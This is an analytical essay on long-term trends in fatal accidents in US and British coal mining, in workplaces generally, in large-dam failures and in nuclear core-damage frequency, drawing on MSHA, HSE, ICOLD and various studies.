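The table uses the counts of miners and deaths in the US Mine Safety and Health Administration's *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*.

| Period | Deaths | Deaths per 100,000 miners per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1907 | 3,242 | 476 |
| 1930 | 2,063 | 320 |
| 1949–51 | 2,013 | 143 |
| 1966–68 | 766 | 183 |
| 1970 | 260 | 180 |
| 1980 | 133 | 53 |
| 1986–95 | 594 | 37 |
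| 1996–2005 | 322 | 28 |
| 2006–15 | 265 | 21 |
| 2016–25 | 101 | 14 |

The rate for the latest decade is about 1/34 of the rate for 1907, but 1907 was the deadliest year on record. The average rate for 1906–10 was 390.

Much of the early improvement probably came from miners spending less time at work. Between 1906–10 and 1926–30, deaths per miner fell by 20%. Over the same years, deaths per hour worked in underground soft-coal mines fell by only 4%, according to figures in Fishback's *Underground accidents in the bituminous coal industry*. Disasters became less common, but the hourly death rate from smaller accidents rose by 9%.

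Changes in working hours have had much less effect on the measured decline since 1970. MSHA puts the death rate at 0.200 per 200,000 hours in 1970, 0.0587 in 1980 and 0.0393 in 2000. Dividing deaths per miner by deaths per hour implies that the average miner worked about 1,800 hours in each of those years, so both measures show the same decline.

That decline slowed after 1980. The rate fell by 71% from 1970 to 1980, halving every five or six years, and has since fallen about 3% a year, halving roughly every 21 years. This slower decline shows no sign of ending. The rate fell by about a quarter from each decade to the next until 2006–15, and then by a third. The last drop was larger partly because the 2010 explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine, which killed 29 miners, raised the 2006–15 rate. Without the explosion, the drop would again have been about a quarter.

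There are now so few deaths that the rate for a single year means very little. In MSHA's *Mine Safety and Health At A Glance*, the death rate per hour worked more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2021, but the number of deaths rose only from 3 to 12.

### Two decades without progress

Between 1949–51 and 1966–68, coal mining deaths fell by 62%, but the death rate rose by 28%, from 143 to 183. Single disasters don't explain the rise. Explosions killed 119 miners at West Frankfort, Illinois, in 1951 and 78 at Farmington, West Virginia, in 1968, but the rate still rises by 22% when both are excluded.

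The choice of starting years matters more. The rate was 214 in 1946–48, so a comparison starting there shows a 15% fall. Strikes and a three-day week kept many miners at home for much of 1949 and early 1950, which lowered their risk for the year without making an hour in the mine any safer. Henderson (1976), in *The Economics of Safety Legislation in Underground Coal Mining*, found a slight downward trend in underground deaths per hour for 1940–69. Mark (2024), in *The Road to Zero*, estimates that a miner's chance of being killed fell by 9% between 1948 and 1968, while the death rate fell by 36% in American industry as a whole and by 49% in steelmaking. The evidence that coal mining stopped getting safer is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it became more dangerous overall.

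Roof falls, which caused about half of all deaths underground, did get worse, even per hour worked. The death rate from them climbed through the 1950s to a post-war peak in 1960. Mechanisation was partly to blame. Loading machines needed room to work, so crews removed the wooden props nearest the coal face, and the machine operator's helper often had to stand under unsupported rock. The machines were also so loud that miners couldn't hear the roof cracking.

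Roof bolts seemed to solve this because they held up the roof without getting in the way. Mark's *The Introduction of Roof Bolting to U.S. Underground Coal Mines (1948-1960)* describes five Alabama mines that produced 19% of their coal under bolted roof over five years. Roof falls killed 49 miners there, only one of them in an accident involving bolted roof. By 1957 more than half of the country's underground soft coal was mined under bolted roof, but the death rate had not improved.

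More than half of the victims died beyond the last row of supports, where bolts could not protect them. Mine operators also used the better technology to save money. At one mine, five-foot bolts in rows of four worked so well that the operator switched to four-foot bolts in rows of three. About 6% of the newly bolted roof then collapsed, which the operator considered acceptable. Coal was losing customers to other fuels, and three out of five mining jobs disappeared between 1948 and 1960. Mark concludes that companies under such pressure will use better supports to get the same safety for less money unless something changes the level of risk they accept.

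The growth of small mines made matters worse, as it later did in China. A federal law of 1952 exempted mines with fewer than 15 underground workers, and the share of underground mines below that limit rose from 63% to 82%. The average mine had 39 workers in 1953 and 17 in 1963. In Henderson's figures, mines with fewer than ten workers had about 2.5 times as many deaths per hour as mines with 20 or more. Exempt mines' share of underground output rose from about 6% to 12%, which would have raised the overall death rate by roughly a tenth. This helps explain the peak around 1960, but it explains less of the high rates of the late 1960s, when small mines were already closing.

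The 1952 law also did little for the larger mines. It was meant to prevent major disasters such as explosions, and it did not address most everyday roof falls. According to Henderson, even the kinds of accident it covered did not become less common relative to other kinds.

### Farmington and the 1969 Coal Act

The Farmington mine exploded on 20 November 1968. Rescuers tried for ten days to reach the miners as the country watched, until further explosions forced the company to seal the mine with the bodies inside. Congress responded with the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969. The Act required inspectors to visit each underground mine four times a year and let them order miners out of dangerous areas. It also required every mine to have a government-approved roof support plan. Operators could be fined up to $10,000 for a violation, and a wilful violation could lead to prison.

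Deaths per 100,000 miners fell from 180 in 1970 to 96 in 1972 and 64 in 1976. The federal table began to include office workers in 1973, which must have lowered the later rates somewhat, but the rate had fallen by almost half before that change.

A shift from underground to surface mining explains little of this decline. In 1968, underground miners had a death rate of about 366 per 100,000, compared with about 72 for everyone else in the industry. But Mark reports that the underground workforce grew by almost 50% over the next eight years, so its share of all coal workers fell only from about 54% to 49%. At 1968 rates, that change would have reduced overall deaths per miner by 6% or 7%, whereas the actual reduction was 71%.

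New technology explains more of the decline, but probably not most of it. Mark reviewed the official reports on fatal roof falls in 1968 and in 1975–76. A miner's risk of dying in a roof fall dropped by two-thirds between those dates. At the larger mines, the death rate from blatant violations of basic rules, such as walking under unsupported roof, dropped by nearly 80%. The rate from roof falls that happened while miners were following the rules dropped by about half. New steel canopies over the machine operators saved some lives, but most of the improvement came from using existing equipment more thoroughly, for instance by installing about 40% more roof bolts per ton of coal.

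Mark works for the agency that enforces the Act, but the reports don't attribute all of the improvement to enforcement. In 1970, inspectors in two districts completed only about a quarter of the required inspections, and many operators had begun to add supports before they had to. Disasters can lead to safer mines even without a new law. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) found that in the second year after a disaster, accident rates at other mines in the same state were 18–80% lower and productivity was 11% lower. Peter Madsen has also found that mine operators learn from disasters elsewhere. Farmington and the Act came so close together that their effects can't be separated in the record. The Act may have mattered most by keeping the disaster's effect from wearing off.

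Henderson concluded that the Act did not reduce fatal accidents. Safety rules take time to follow, and if miners spend two hours of an eight-hour shift on safe compliance work, deaths per hour fall by a quarter even though cutting coal is as dangerous as before. He therefore preferred to measure deaths per ton, which had been falling before the Act and continued to fall at about the same pace.

The objection is sound, but the effect is too small to explain the fall in death rates. In his own data, underground deaths per million hours fell 60%, from 1.21 in 1970 to 0.49 in 1973. Dilution alone could have produced that fall only if miners had spent nearly five hours of every shift on completely safe work. Deaths per ton fell steadily both before and after the Act, but for different reasons. Before the Act, they fell because each miner produced more coal every year. Afterwards, underground output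 dropped from 342 million tons in 1968 to 285 million in 1973 while the workforce grew, so deaths per ton would have risen if mining had remained as dangerous per hour.

Henderson's claims about the Act's costs were better supported. Coal became more expensive to produce, and together with a 1966 law that ended the small-mine exemption, the Act drove many small mines out of business. The number of underground soft-coal mines fell from 6,229 in 1965 to 1,737 in 1973. The closures themselves made the industry safer. Small mines had 31% of roof-fall deaths in 1968 but only 10% of the hours worked, so closing all of them would have cut the death rate from roof falls by about 23%.

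Technology became more important later. Roof-fall death rates stayed roughly level for about a decade after 1976. By 1990, nearly every bolting machine had an arm that held up the roof while the operator worked. Mines then began using long, flexible cable bolts, and between 2005 and 2013 the number of large roof falls dropped by 70%. 2016 was the first year in which no American soft-coal miner died in a roof fall.

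By 1968, death rates in coal mining had been flat for two decades. The plateau reflected how much the industry was willing to spend on safety, and it ended when the industry became willing to spend more. The trade magazine *Coal Age* had pointed out in 1960 that most mines could more than halve their accidents from falling rock by applying well-known principles. An analyst looking at the death rates in 1968 could still have wrongly concluded that they could fall no further.

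### Britain's coal mines

Murray and Silvestre, in *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900*, report that the risk of a fatal accident in coal mines fell by 50–75% over that period everywhere they studied except Prussia. They attribute much of this decline to many small improvements, especially in lamps and ventilation.

Safety lamps and ventilation in coal mines had to improve together. Methane seeps out of coal and explodes if it meets a flame, so miners used lamps that kept the flame apart from the surrounding air. Better ventilation carried the gas away, at first with a furnace that drew air up a shaft and later with large mechanical fans. But the early lamps were designed for still air, and the stronger draught kept blowing them out. A miner then had to walk as far as three miles to a lamp shop or risk relighting the lamp where there might be gas. Belgian and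 French engineers developed lamps that stayed lit in moving air, which made stronger fans practical.

British government inspectors had been going underground since 1850, and the law gradually gave them more to enforce. As in America, the effect of inspection is hard to separate from that of equipment, but Roberts, Carter and colleagues (2021), in *Forgotten fatalities*, show which hazards shrank. In South Wales, roof falls and explosions caused 55% of mining deaths in 1900–38, 46% in 1948–69 and 24% in 1970–78. Deaths from these hazards, which roof supports, ventilation and safety lamps were meant to control, fell faster than deaths from other causes.

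Britain's death rate kept falling through the middle of the century, without the reversal seen in the United States. Hansard (1950), the record of Parliament, gives rates equivalent to 75 deaths per 100,000 mineworkers in 1945 and 61 in 1949. Hansard (1988) gives 30 for 1970 and 17 for 1980. From 1945 to 1980 the rate fell by about 4% a year, halving about every 16 years. An American coal miner was twice as likely as a British one to be killed at work in 1949, and six times as likely in 1970. American mines had access to much the same knowledge, so their stagnation in those years was not inevitable.

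The British rates can also mislead in two ways. The death rate for January 1984 to March 1985 is only 12.6, but most miners were on strike for the last twelve of those fifteen months and still counted as employed. It rose to 18.2 the following year. The serious injury rate more than tripled between 1970 and 1987–88 while the death rate fell by 71%, but the rules for reporting injuries changed in 1981 and 1986, so injury rates from before and after those changes can't be compared.

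Death rates from the last years of British coal mining are too erratic to show whether it was still getting safer when it ended, because so few miners were left. Coal employed 1.27 million people in 1920 and 732 in 2017. With 732 workers, one death in a year gives a rate of 137 per 100,000, and no deaths gives a rate of zero. Seven miners died in 2010–19, four of them when water flooded the Gleision mine in South Wales. The average death rate over those years was around 24 per 100,000 a year, about the same as in the 1970s. But even if the seven deaths had been independent, the true risk could have been anywhere from 10 to 50 per 100,000.

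### All workplaces in Britain and the United States

The record for British work as a whole is longer and steadier. The death rates in the table come from Roberts and colleagues and exclude the armed forces and people working at sea. The last column is calculated from the approximate midpoints of the periods.

| Period | Deaths per 100,000 workers per year | Average yearly fall since the row above |
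|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 26 | |
| 1920s | 16 | 1.9% |
| Late 1940s | 8.4 | 2.8% |
| 1970s | 3.0 | 3.7% |
| 2010–19 | 0.5 | 4.4% |

The accident rate's halving time shortened over more than a century, from 36 years to about 15, whereas a power law predicts that it would lengthen.

But some of that fall came from people moving from dangerous jobs to safer ones. About 6% of British workers in the 1920s were coal miners. They were 5.7 times as likely to be killed at work as the average worker, so they accounted for about a third of the deaths. Closing every mine would have cut the national rate by 30%, from 16 to about 11. That is a large effect for one industry, but much smaller than the actual fall of 97%.

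From 1946 to 1989, coal miners remained eight to ten times as likely to be killed as the average worker, so mining was becoming safer about as fast as work in general. If the national rate had fallen only because people left dangerous work, miners' risk would have risen steadily relative to the average. Most of the improvement in those decades therefore probably came from jobs becoming safer rather than from a change in the mix of jobs.

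The mix of jobs seems to have mattered more since then. Roberts and colleagues found that relative risks have risen since the 1970s or 1980s in all three armed forces, sea fishing and coal mining. By 2010–19, fishing was 114 times as dangerous as average work, up from 48 times in the 1970s, although its own death rate had fallen by about 60%. One reason could be that the average job is now in an office or shop. The evidence is more direct for non-fatal injuries. *Trends and context to rates of workplace injury*, a report from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, found that the shift from manual to non-manual jobs largely drove the decline. History of Occupational Safety and Health's *Reflections on Robens* attributes "a good part" of the fall in these injuries to the same shift. Neither result settles the question for deaths, but together they make it unwise to assume that the fall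 accelerated because engineers and managers got better at their work every decade.

Britain's latest rate is 0.37 work-related deaths per 100,000 workers. HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026) counts 126 deaths in the year to March 2026, compared with 217 twenty years earlier and 495 in 1981. A year before, HSE's *124 workers killed in work-related accidents in 2024/25 (RIDDOR)* described the rate as "broadly flat" over the last decade or so. After updating its model, HSE now says the rate is still falling, but more slowly. If the earlier fall of 4.4% a year had continued, the rate would be about 0.31. The difference between that and the actual rate is probably a little too large to be chance.

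These counts leave out workers killed in road accidents and, more importantly, those killed by disease. HSE estimates that past exposure to dust and chemicals at work causes about 13,000 deaths a year from lung disease and cancer, about a hundred times the number killed in accidents. Roof bolting shows how preventing accidents can increase the risk of disease. Drilling holes for the bolts filled the air with silica dust, and in 1957 nearly half of the American mines that used bolts had no dust control except respirators.

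The American rate of fatal work injuries has stalled. It fell from about 61 per 100,000 workers in 1913 to 3.5 in 2018, according to Financial Advisor's *More Older Americans Are On The Job And Dying There Too*, and the real fall was larger because the early count was less complete. But in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fatal work injuries down in 2024* (2026), the rate stays between 3.3 and 3.7 from 2015 to 2024, and a straight line fitted to the ten values is nearly level. With about 5,000 deaths a year, random variation is too small to hide much of a trend. A decline of 4% a year from 2015 would have brought the rate down to about 2.4 by 2024.

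The rate did fall in the last two of those years, from 3.7 to 3.3, but this may not mean workplaces became safer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries Summary, 2024* (2026) counts 213 fewer deaths in 2024 than in 2023, and a drop in drug and alcohol overdoses accounts for 102 of that decrease.

The American count also includes murders, suicides and road crashes, which is one reason it is so much higher than Britain's. Without overdoses, violence and all transport deaths, the 2024 American rate would be about 1.3, still more than three times the British rate. In both countries, safety may have improved more than the rates show, because the workforce is ageing. In Britain, workers aged 65 and over are four times as likely to be killed at work as the average worker.

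## Large dams: separating better construction from ageing

Airlines and mines replace their equipment every few decades, but a large dam can stay in service for more than a century. Dams are therefore closer to a permanent safeguard than anything else with a long accident record. Their failures are also harder to interpret, because an old dam may collapse from a construction mistake, decayed materials, or a flood that was too big for it.

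Telling these causes apart requires considering the year of construction, the dam's age and the calendar year. Because any two of these determine the third, no amount of data can separate steady trends in them. For example, if the failure rate dropped by 2% every calendar year, the figures would be the same as if dams became 2% safer with each later year of construction and another 2% safer with each year of age.

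Abrupt changes, such as a cluster of failures just after construction, are easier to attribute, as are failures with a known cause. In 1943 British bombers breached Germany's Möhne and Eder dams, which dated from 1913 and 1914. A table of failures by year of construction includes both in the 1901–25 group, although the builders were not at fault.

### Year of construction

The main worldwide record of dam failures is Bulletin 188 of the International Commission on Large Dams (ICOLD, 2019), which lists 322 failures up to May 2018 and uses 311 of them to calculate rates. ICOLD counts a dam as large if it is more than 15 metres high, or more than 5 metres high with a reservoir of over 3 million cubic metres. A dam has failed if it releases its water uncontrollably or loses its structural integrity. ICOLD leaves out dams that hold mine waste.

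Of the dams built by 1900, 4.22% had failed by 2018. The share was 3.29% for dams built in 1901–25, 1.15% for 1926–50, 0.59% for 1951–75, 0.29% for 1976–2000 and 0.38% for those built after 2000.

Older dams have had more time to fail, so these shares exaggerate the improvement. Comparing dams at the same age is fairer. ICOLD also gives the proportion of each group's failures that came during construction or the first five years of operation, so we can calculate the share of dams that failed that early. This share fell from 1.7% for dams built in 1901–25 to 0.17% for those built in 1976–2000, then rose to 0.38% for the newest dams. In the raw shares, the newest dams look about a third worse than those of the previous period, but at the same age they look more than twice as bad.

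### Failures per dam per year

ICOLD measures the trend over calendar time by dividing the number of failures in each period by the number of dams standing at its end. This ratio was 1.42% for 1901–25, 0.20% for 1976–2000 and 0.12% since 2000. But the last period covers only about 17 and a half years, while the others cover 25. If failures had continued at the same pace for 25 years, there would have been about 57 instead of 40, and the ratio would have been 0.17%.

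A yearly rate avoids this problem. There were 1,588 dams at the end of 1900 and 3,808 at the end of 1925, an average of about 2,700. Over 25 years that makes roughly 67,000 dam-years, so the 54 failures in that period give a rate of 8 per 10,000 dam-years. The same calculation for 2001–18 gives 40 failures in about 559,000 dam-years, or 0.7 per 10,000.

| Period | Failures | Failures per 10,000 dam-years | New dams that failed within five years | Failures per 10,000 dam-years, dams over five years old |
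|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1901–25 | 54 | 8.0 | 1.7% | 3.0 |
| 1926–50 | 41 | 2.9 | 0.5% | 1.8 |
| 1951–75 | 77 | 2.3 | 0.35% | 1.2 |
| 1976–2000 | 63 | 1.0 | 0.17% | 0.8 |
| 2001–18 | 40 | 0.7 | 0.38% | 0.6 |

The yearly rate fell elevenfold in about a century, halving about every 28 years, whereas the risk of flying halved every nine years. Between the last two periods, the published ratio fell by about 40%, but the yearly rate fell by only 28%. If the underlying risk had not changed, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about 12% of the time.

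Part of the long decline came from the world building far fewer new dams, which are the most likely to fail. Dams in their first five years made up about 17% of dam-years in 1951–75 but only 3% in 2001–18. If young and old dams had both stayed as likely to fail as they were in 1951–75, this shift alone would have cut the overall rate from 2.3 to 1.4 per 10,000. The rest of the fall, from 1.4 to 0.7, came mostly from older dams failing less often. The last column of the table is approximate because it assumes that early failures happened in the same period as construction, but its values fall with every row even though the dams were getting older.

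### Early failure and old age

A dam's first serious test comes when its reservoir fills. *Dam Failure*, a reference page from the UN's disaster-risk office (UNDRR), describes the Malpasset dam in southern France, completed in 1954. Its reservoir took five years longer to fill than planned. In December 1959 a flash flood raised the water, and the dam gave way on a faulted rock foundation that nobody had investigated properly. The failure killed more than 400 people.

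Earth dams have a different weakness, internal erosion. Water seeping through the dam or the ground beneath it carries away soil and opens a channel, which lets in more water and grows until the dam collapses. A badly compacted layer or a leaky foundation tends to show up early. ICOLD's table of failures by age includes 80 internal-erosion failures of earth and rock dams. Of these, 46 happened in the dam's first ten years and only 13 after thirty years.

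In ICOLD's breakdown of failures for each construction period, about half happened in a dam's first five years, though its conclusion gives the first ten. This fits the early part of the bathtub curve, where the failure rate starts high and then falls. That early fall is beyond serious doubt, but the evidence that the rate rises again in old age is less certain.

Opyrchał and Bąk (2026), in *Hazard function, reliability function and mean time to failure of dams*, fit a hazard curve that never rises with age to ICOLD data on dams built up to 1986. The hazard falls at first and then stays constant at 8.7 failures per million dam-years, from which they calculate a mean time to failure of about 113,000 years. This is correct if the hazard stays constant, but nobody has observed a dam for anything like that long. About 1 in 1,000 thirty-year-olds in a rich country dies each year, and the same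 calculation would wrongly give them an average of a thousand more years to live. The constant hazard is also only about a sixth of the failure rate for dams over five years old in 2001–18.

American records do seem to show a rising failure rate. *Estimated Rates of Failure for Dams in the United States* (Dupuis, de Melo and Rix, 2023) combined 2,694 failures of dams of all sizes with 5.6 million dam-years of service.

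| Age of dam | Failures per 10,000 dam-years |
|---|---|
| 0–5 years | 18.3 |
| 5–10 | 6.9 |
| 10–20 | 3.6 |
| 20–50 | 2.6 |
| 50–100 | 4.3 |
| 100–200 | 6.1 |

Only earth and rock dams have a higher rate after 50 years. The rates for concrete, masonry and timber dams keep falling.

Some of this rise must come from when the dams were built. Dams more than a century old date from before the 1920s, and American dams of that era have a rate of 12 per 10,000, about six times that of dams built in 1950–70. So the oldest age groups contain the worst-built dams. Dupuis and colleagues found that the rate declines with age within every construction era. Their regression, which adjusts for era and type, puts the rate for dams aged 50–100 about a third below that for dams aged 20–50, although the margin of error is wide enough to include a rise. It also assumes that all types age alike, so it could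 miss deterioration in earth dams. Such deterioration would not be surprising, because the metal outlet pipes under many small American dams corrode after some decades, and water leaking along them can start internal erosion.

Data on dams' ages at failure are unreliable. In Dupuis's figures, which cover U.S. dams of all sizes, about 41% of failures happened in the first ten years. NPDP's *Dam Failures in the U.S.*, a summary of Stanford University's database with the same scope, puts the share at about 12%. Many old failure reports give no year of construction, so an analyst has to guess the dam's age or leave it unknown.

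According to the United Nations University, most of the world's large dams date from 1930–70 and had design lives of 50 to 100 years, so there will soon be better evidence on the effects of ageing. But a design life is a planning figure, and owners can replace gates, add drains and enlarge spillways, the channels that carry floodwater past a dam. PreventionWeb gives the average age of Britain's large dams as 106 years, yet no dam failure has killed anyone in Britain since 1925. Among ICOLD's 253 failures with a known technical cause, decaying material caused three.

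### China's missing failures

All of ICOLD's rates leave out about 23,800 Asian dams and 11 failures. These dams are almost certainly China's, since the full list contains exactly 11 Chinese failures. ICOLD excluded them because Asia's failure rate was implausibly low, at 0.19% of dams compared with about 0.8–1.5% on most other continents.

The true Chinese number is much higher. Three Gorges Probe (1998), a publication critical of China's dam building, reports that 2,976 Chinese dams had collapsed by 1980, 554 of them in 1973 alone. Most were small, but 2 were large and 117 medium-sized by China's definitions. A medium-sized dam in China holds between 10 and 100 million cubic metres (Three Gorges Probe, 2002), so nearly all 117 would be large by ICOLD's standard. That makes about 119 failures of large dams by 1980, more than ten times the number on ICOLD's list for all years.

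Rana, Ghahramani and colleagues (2022) tried to fill the gap by extrapolation. The University of Waterloo's summary of their work, *Historical frequency and impact of dam failures*, gives an estimate of 394 to 608 failures of large reservoir dams between 1965 and 2020, a period in which 33,424 such dams were built. The cumulative failure rate, which is total failures to date divided by total dams built to date, stayed fairly constant at 1.2–1.8%. Excluding China, it is about 0.7%.

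A cumulative failure rate can stay constant for half a century while the yearly rate falls. Construction of large dams has dropped by more than 90% since its peak in the 1970s, and the number of failures has dropped almost in proportion. Meanwhile the number of dams standing has kept growing, so each one has become less likely to fail in a given year. The estimate does challenge the idea that builders got better, because better building should have made failures fall faster than construction.

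The strength of the challenge depends on the extrapolation. Chinese failures make up much of the total, so whether the cumulative rate looks level or falling depends partly on how the estimate spreads them over the years. The count for 1973 suggests that Chinese failures peaked in the 1970s. If so, adding them to ICOLD's yearly rates would make the decline since then steeper.

ICOLD's list has gaps outside China too. The new bulletin added 65 pre-1993 failures that were missing from earlier ICOLD lists, about a quarter of all failures now known from that period.

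### Whether the newest dams are worse

The rise in early failures among dams built after 2000 is based on ten cases. If new dams were no more dangerous than those of 1976–2000, the chance of seeing so many would be about 4%. ICOLD suggests that the internet has simply made failures easier to find. Its register may also lag behind construction, which would undercount new dams and overstate their failure rate.

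US data show the same upturn, but it can disappear under a different assumption about when some of the dams were built. *Uncertainty Analysis for Large Dam Failure Frequencies Based on Historical Data* (Ferrante, Bensi and Mitman) covers US dams over 12 metres high built between 1900 and 2006. The yearly failure rate falls from 6.4 per 10,000 for dams built in 1900–20 to 1.4 for 1960–80, then rises to 4.0 for 1980–2006. These figures assume that every failed dam with an unknown completion date failed as soon as it was finished. If those dams instead stood for 19.5 years, the average for failed dams with known dates, the newest group's rate drops to 1.2. About nine of that group's 13 failures are therefore included only because of the assumption about completion dates.

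Post-1990 American dams also have a high rate in Dupuis's data, 14.4 per 10,000, much of it because they are young. At the average rates for each age, a dam's first twenty years would give a rate of about 8 per 10,000. Dupuis and colleagues attribute the excess mainly to better reporting.

Moreno-Rodenas, Mantilla-Jones and Valero (2025), from the Dutch institutes Deltares and IHE Delft and Imperial College London, make the strongest claim that new dams are worse. According to Wodne Sprawy's report on the study, *New dams pose increased risk of failure. Scientists call for investment*, the team used ICOLD's register of 62,000 dams to analyse failures from 1900 to 2024 by several factors at once, including age, climate and national wealth. They found that risk fell by an average of 30% a decade in the late twentieth century. A dam's risk is highest in its first five years and rises again after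 about fifty. Dams built in the last decade are especially risky, above all earth dams in poor tropical and monsoon countries.

Analysing the factors together is better than reading separate tables for age and construction year, because it can compare dams of similar age in similar places. But it can't correct for incomplete records, so if journalists and satellites now detect failures that would have gone unnoticed in 1980, better reporting will look like higher risk. Splitting the few recent failures by height, material and wealth also leaves very few in each group. The forecast of 23 failures in 2023–35 excludes dams not yet built, which will be in their most dangerous years.

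According to Wodne Sprawy, the study's explanation is that floods have grown, not that engineers know less. That fits the older dams better than the new ones. ICOLD found that the main technical problem in dams built after 2000 was geotechnical, meaning it involved the soil or rock in and under the dam. One of these dams was a saddle dam in Laos (a secondary dam that closes a low point in a reservoir's rim), which collapsed in 2018 as the reservoir filled. It failed during a flood, but ICOLD lists the mode of failure as internal erosion. Climate change doesn't explain a poor foundation, but hasty construction or weak supervision might, and both may be more common where most new dams are being built.

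### Floods and the Derna disaster

Overtopping occurs when water rises over the crest of a dam and flows down the far side. Concrete can often withstand this for a while, but an earth dam may wash away within hours. Overtopping caused 101 of the 232 failures of earth and rock dams in ICOLD's table by construction year, more than any other mode. Unlike internal erosion, it remains a danger throughout a dam's life, because the weather doesn't depend on the dam's age. About a third of overtopping failures involved dams at least thirty years old.

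Engineers size a spillway for a design flood, the largest flood they expect the dam to survive. If that flood comes once in 1,000 years on average, the dam faces a 0.1% chance each year of a bigger one, however sound its walls are. If the climate changes so that such floods come every 500 years, the hazard doubles without any change in the dam. Among the failures for which ICOLD knows the flood's size, 59 happened in floods below the design level and 33 in floods above it. Smaller floods are more common, but gates also jam, and some early engineers set the design flood too low because they had few years of river data.

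Since 2000, 70% of failures have happened during floods. *Historical changes in overtopping probability of dams in the United States* (2025) gives some evidence that the danger is growing. It re-estimated the chance of overtopping at 33 American dams over successive 30-year windows between 1973 and 2022, and more of them moved out of the "very low" category. The study excluded dams affected by upstream regulation, according to Florida State University's *FAMU-FSU research identifies U.S. dams at greatest risk of overtopping*. The 33 are not a random sample, so their trend may not hold for other American dams.

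In September 2023, Storm Daniel dropped 414 mm of rain on part of eastern Libya in 24 hours, and two flood-control dams above the city of Derna collapsed during the night. Scientific American's *Dams Worldwide Are at Risk of Catastrophic Failure* reported soon afterwards that overtopping had probably caused the collapse. The death toll is still uncertain. Gulf Times' *Libya presses on rebuilding flood-ravaged Derna but the trauma lingers* (2026) gives almost 4,000. *Assessing flash flood erosion following storm Daniel in Libya* gives 5,898 casualties and 8,000 missing along the whole affected coast, and Werner and Mohamed's *Dams at increasing danger of collapse due to climate change and conflict* gives 6,000 to 20,000.

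A Yugoslav company had built both dams in the 1970s, a fairly good period for dam construction, and they were decades past their dangerous early years. The average for dams over five years old would have put the risk to each at about 1 in 18,000 a year. But that average comes mostly from dams whose owners kept inspecting and repairing them, so it was a poor guide to these two. Libya had hired a Turkish company in 2007 to repair them, but the work stopped when the 2011 revolution began and was still unfinished in 2023.

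## Nuclear power: judging a trend from very few severe accidents

ICOLD lists 322 failures of large dams, but lists of core melts in nuclear reactors contain only three to ten, depending on who compiled them, so a single accident can change the estimated rate by a third. Engineers therefore also calculate the risk from the failure rates of individual parts, and study near misses, which are much more common.

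A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops because it is still radioactive. If the cooling water supply fails for long enough, the fuel overheats and begins to melt, which engineers call core damage. The harm outside then depends largely on the containment, a strong sealed building around the reactor. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, about half the core melted, but the containment kept in nearly all the most harmful material. The Chernobyl reactor, which exploded in 1986, had no such building.

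### Calculating core damage frequency

Core damage frequency is the expected number of core-damage accidents per reactor-year. Analysts calculate it using probabilistic safety assessment (PSA). They draw an event tree, which starts from a disturbance and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. They calculate the chance of each branch using a fault tree, which combines the failure rates of the system's parts.

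Suppose a plant loses its connection to the power grid. Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette (2021), in *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models*, use US data in which this happens about 0.031 times per reactor-year, and they put the chance that nobody restores the connection in time at 2–12%, or 7% on average. If the plant has two diesel generators and each has a 5% chance of failing when needed, the frequency of core damage by this route is

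0.031 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.07 ≈ 0.0000054

or about 1 in 180,000 reactor-years. With four generators the same method gives 1 in 74 million.

Both results assume the generators fail independently. Ayoub and colleagues instead assume that 2–20% of a component's failures have a cause that also disables its backups. If the share is 10%, the frequency is about 1 in 66,000 with two generators and 1 in 92,000 with four. Doubling the number of generators then reduces the risk by less than a third, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause.

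A full assessment adds up many such routes. Ayoub and colleagues' model of a typical Westinghouse reactor has more than two million combinations of failures that lead to core damage. Their combined frequency is 1 in 26,000 reactor-years, with a 90% range from 1 in 59,000 to 1 in 14,000. The model covers only a running reactor and leaves out accidents that begin with an earthquake or a flood.

### Fukushima's generators

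On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the grid, and its diesel generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site and disabled 12 of its 13 backup generators (Raju 2014, *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*). If each generator had an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of losing exactly 12 in the same year would be about 1 in 85 billion.

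Most of the generators were in basements, as was much of the equipment that distributed their power. The one that survived, an air-cooled generator in a separate building, kept two reactors safe while three others melted down. More generators in the same basements would not have helped, just as more copies of an AI safeguard would not protect against a flaw they all share.

A probabilistic safety assessment can include tsunamis only if somebody can estimate how often waves of each height will reach the site. If those estimates are all ten times too low, so is the calculated risk of core damage from tsunamis.

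### Counting core melts

Another way to estimate the accident frequency is to divide past accidents by past reactor-years. Rose and Sweeting's *How safe is nuclear power?* (2016) arrives at one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years. Their *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (2018) explains that they count four accidents in 14,766 reactor-years: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima and a much less famous one in 1967 at the Chapelcross plant in Scotland.

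Raju omits Chapelcross but includes two accidents at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. One of the French accidents melted about 50 kg of fuel, compared with tens of tonnes at Three Mile Island. Rose and Sweeting exclude Windscale, a 1957 fire in a military reactor, but IMechE, the British mechanical engineers' institution, included it in a count made before Fukushima. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* has the widest count, with ten events, but adds that the true risk is lower than this count suggests.

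| Count | Accidents | Reactor-years | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMechE, before Fukushima | 3 | 14,000 | 1 in 4,600 | 1 in 22,600 to 1 in 1,600 |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 13,500 to 1 in 1,400 |
| Raju, Fukushima as one | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 6,900 to 1 in 1,200 |
| Raju, Fukushima as three | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 4,400 to 1 in 970 |
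| Visualizing Energy | 10 | 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 1,000 |

Rose and Sweeting give their own interval, and the others come from the same formula for independent random events. Raju prefers to count Fukushima as three accidents because three reactors melted down, which makes sense for estimating the average risk per reactor. But the three meltdowns had the same cause, so they provide only about as much evidence as one accident, and the interval in the row that counts them separately is too narrow.

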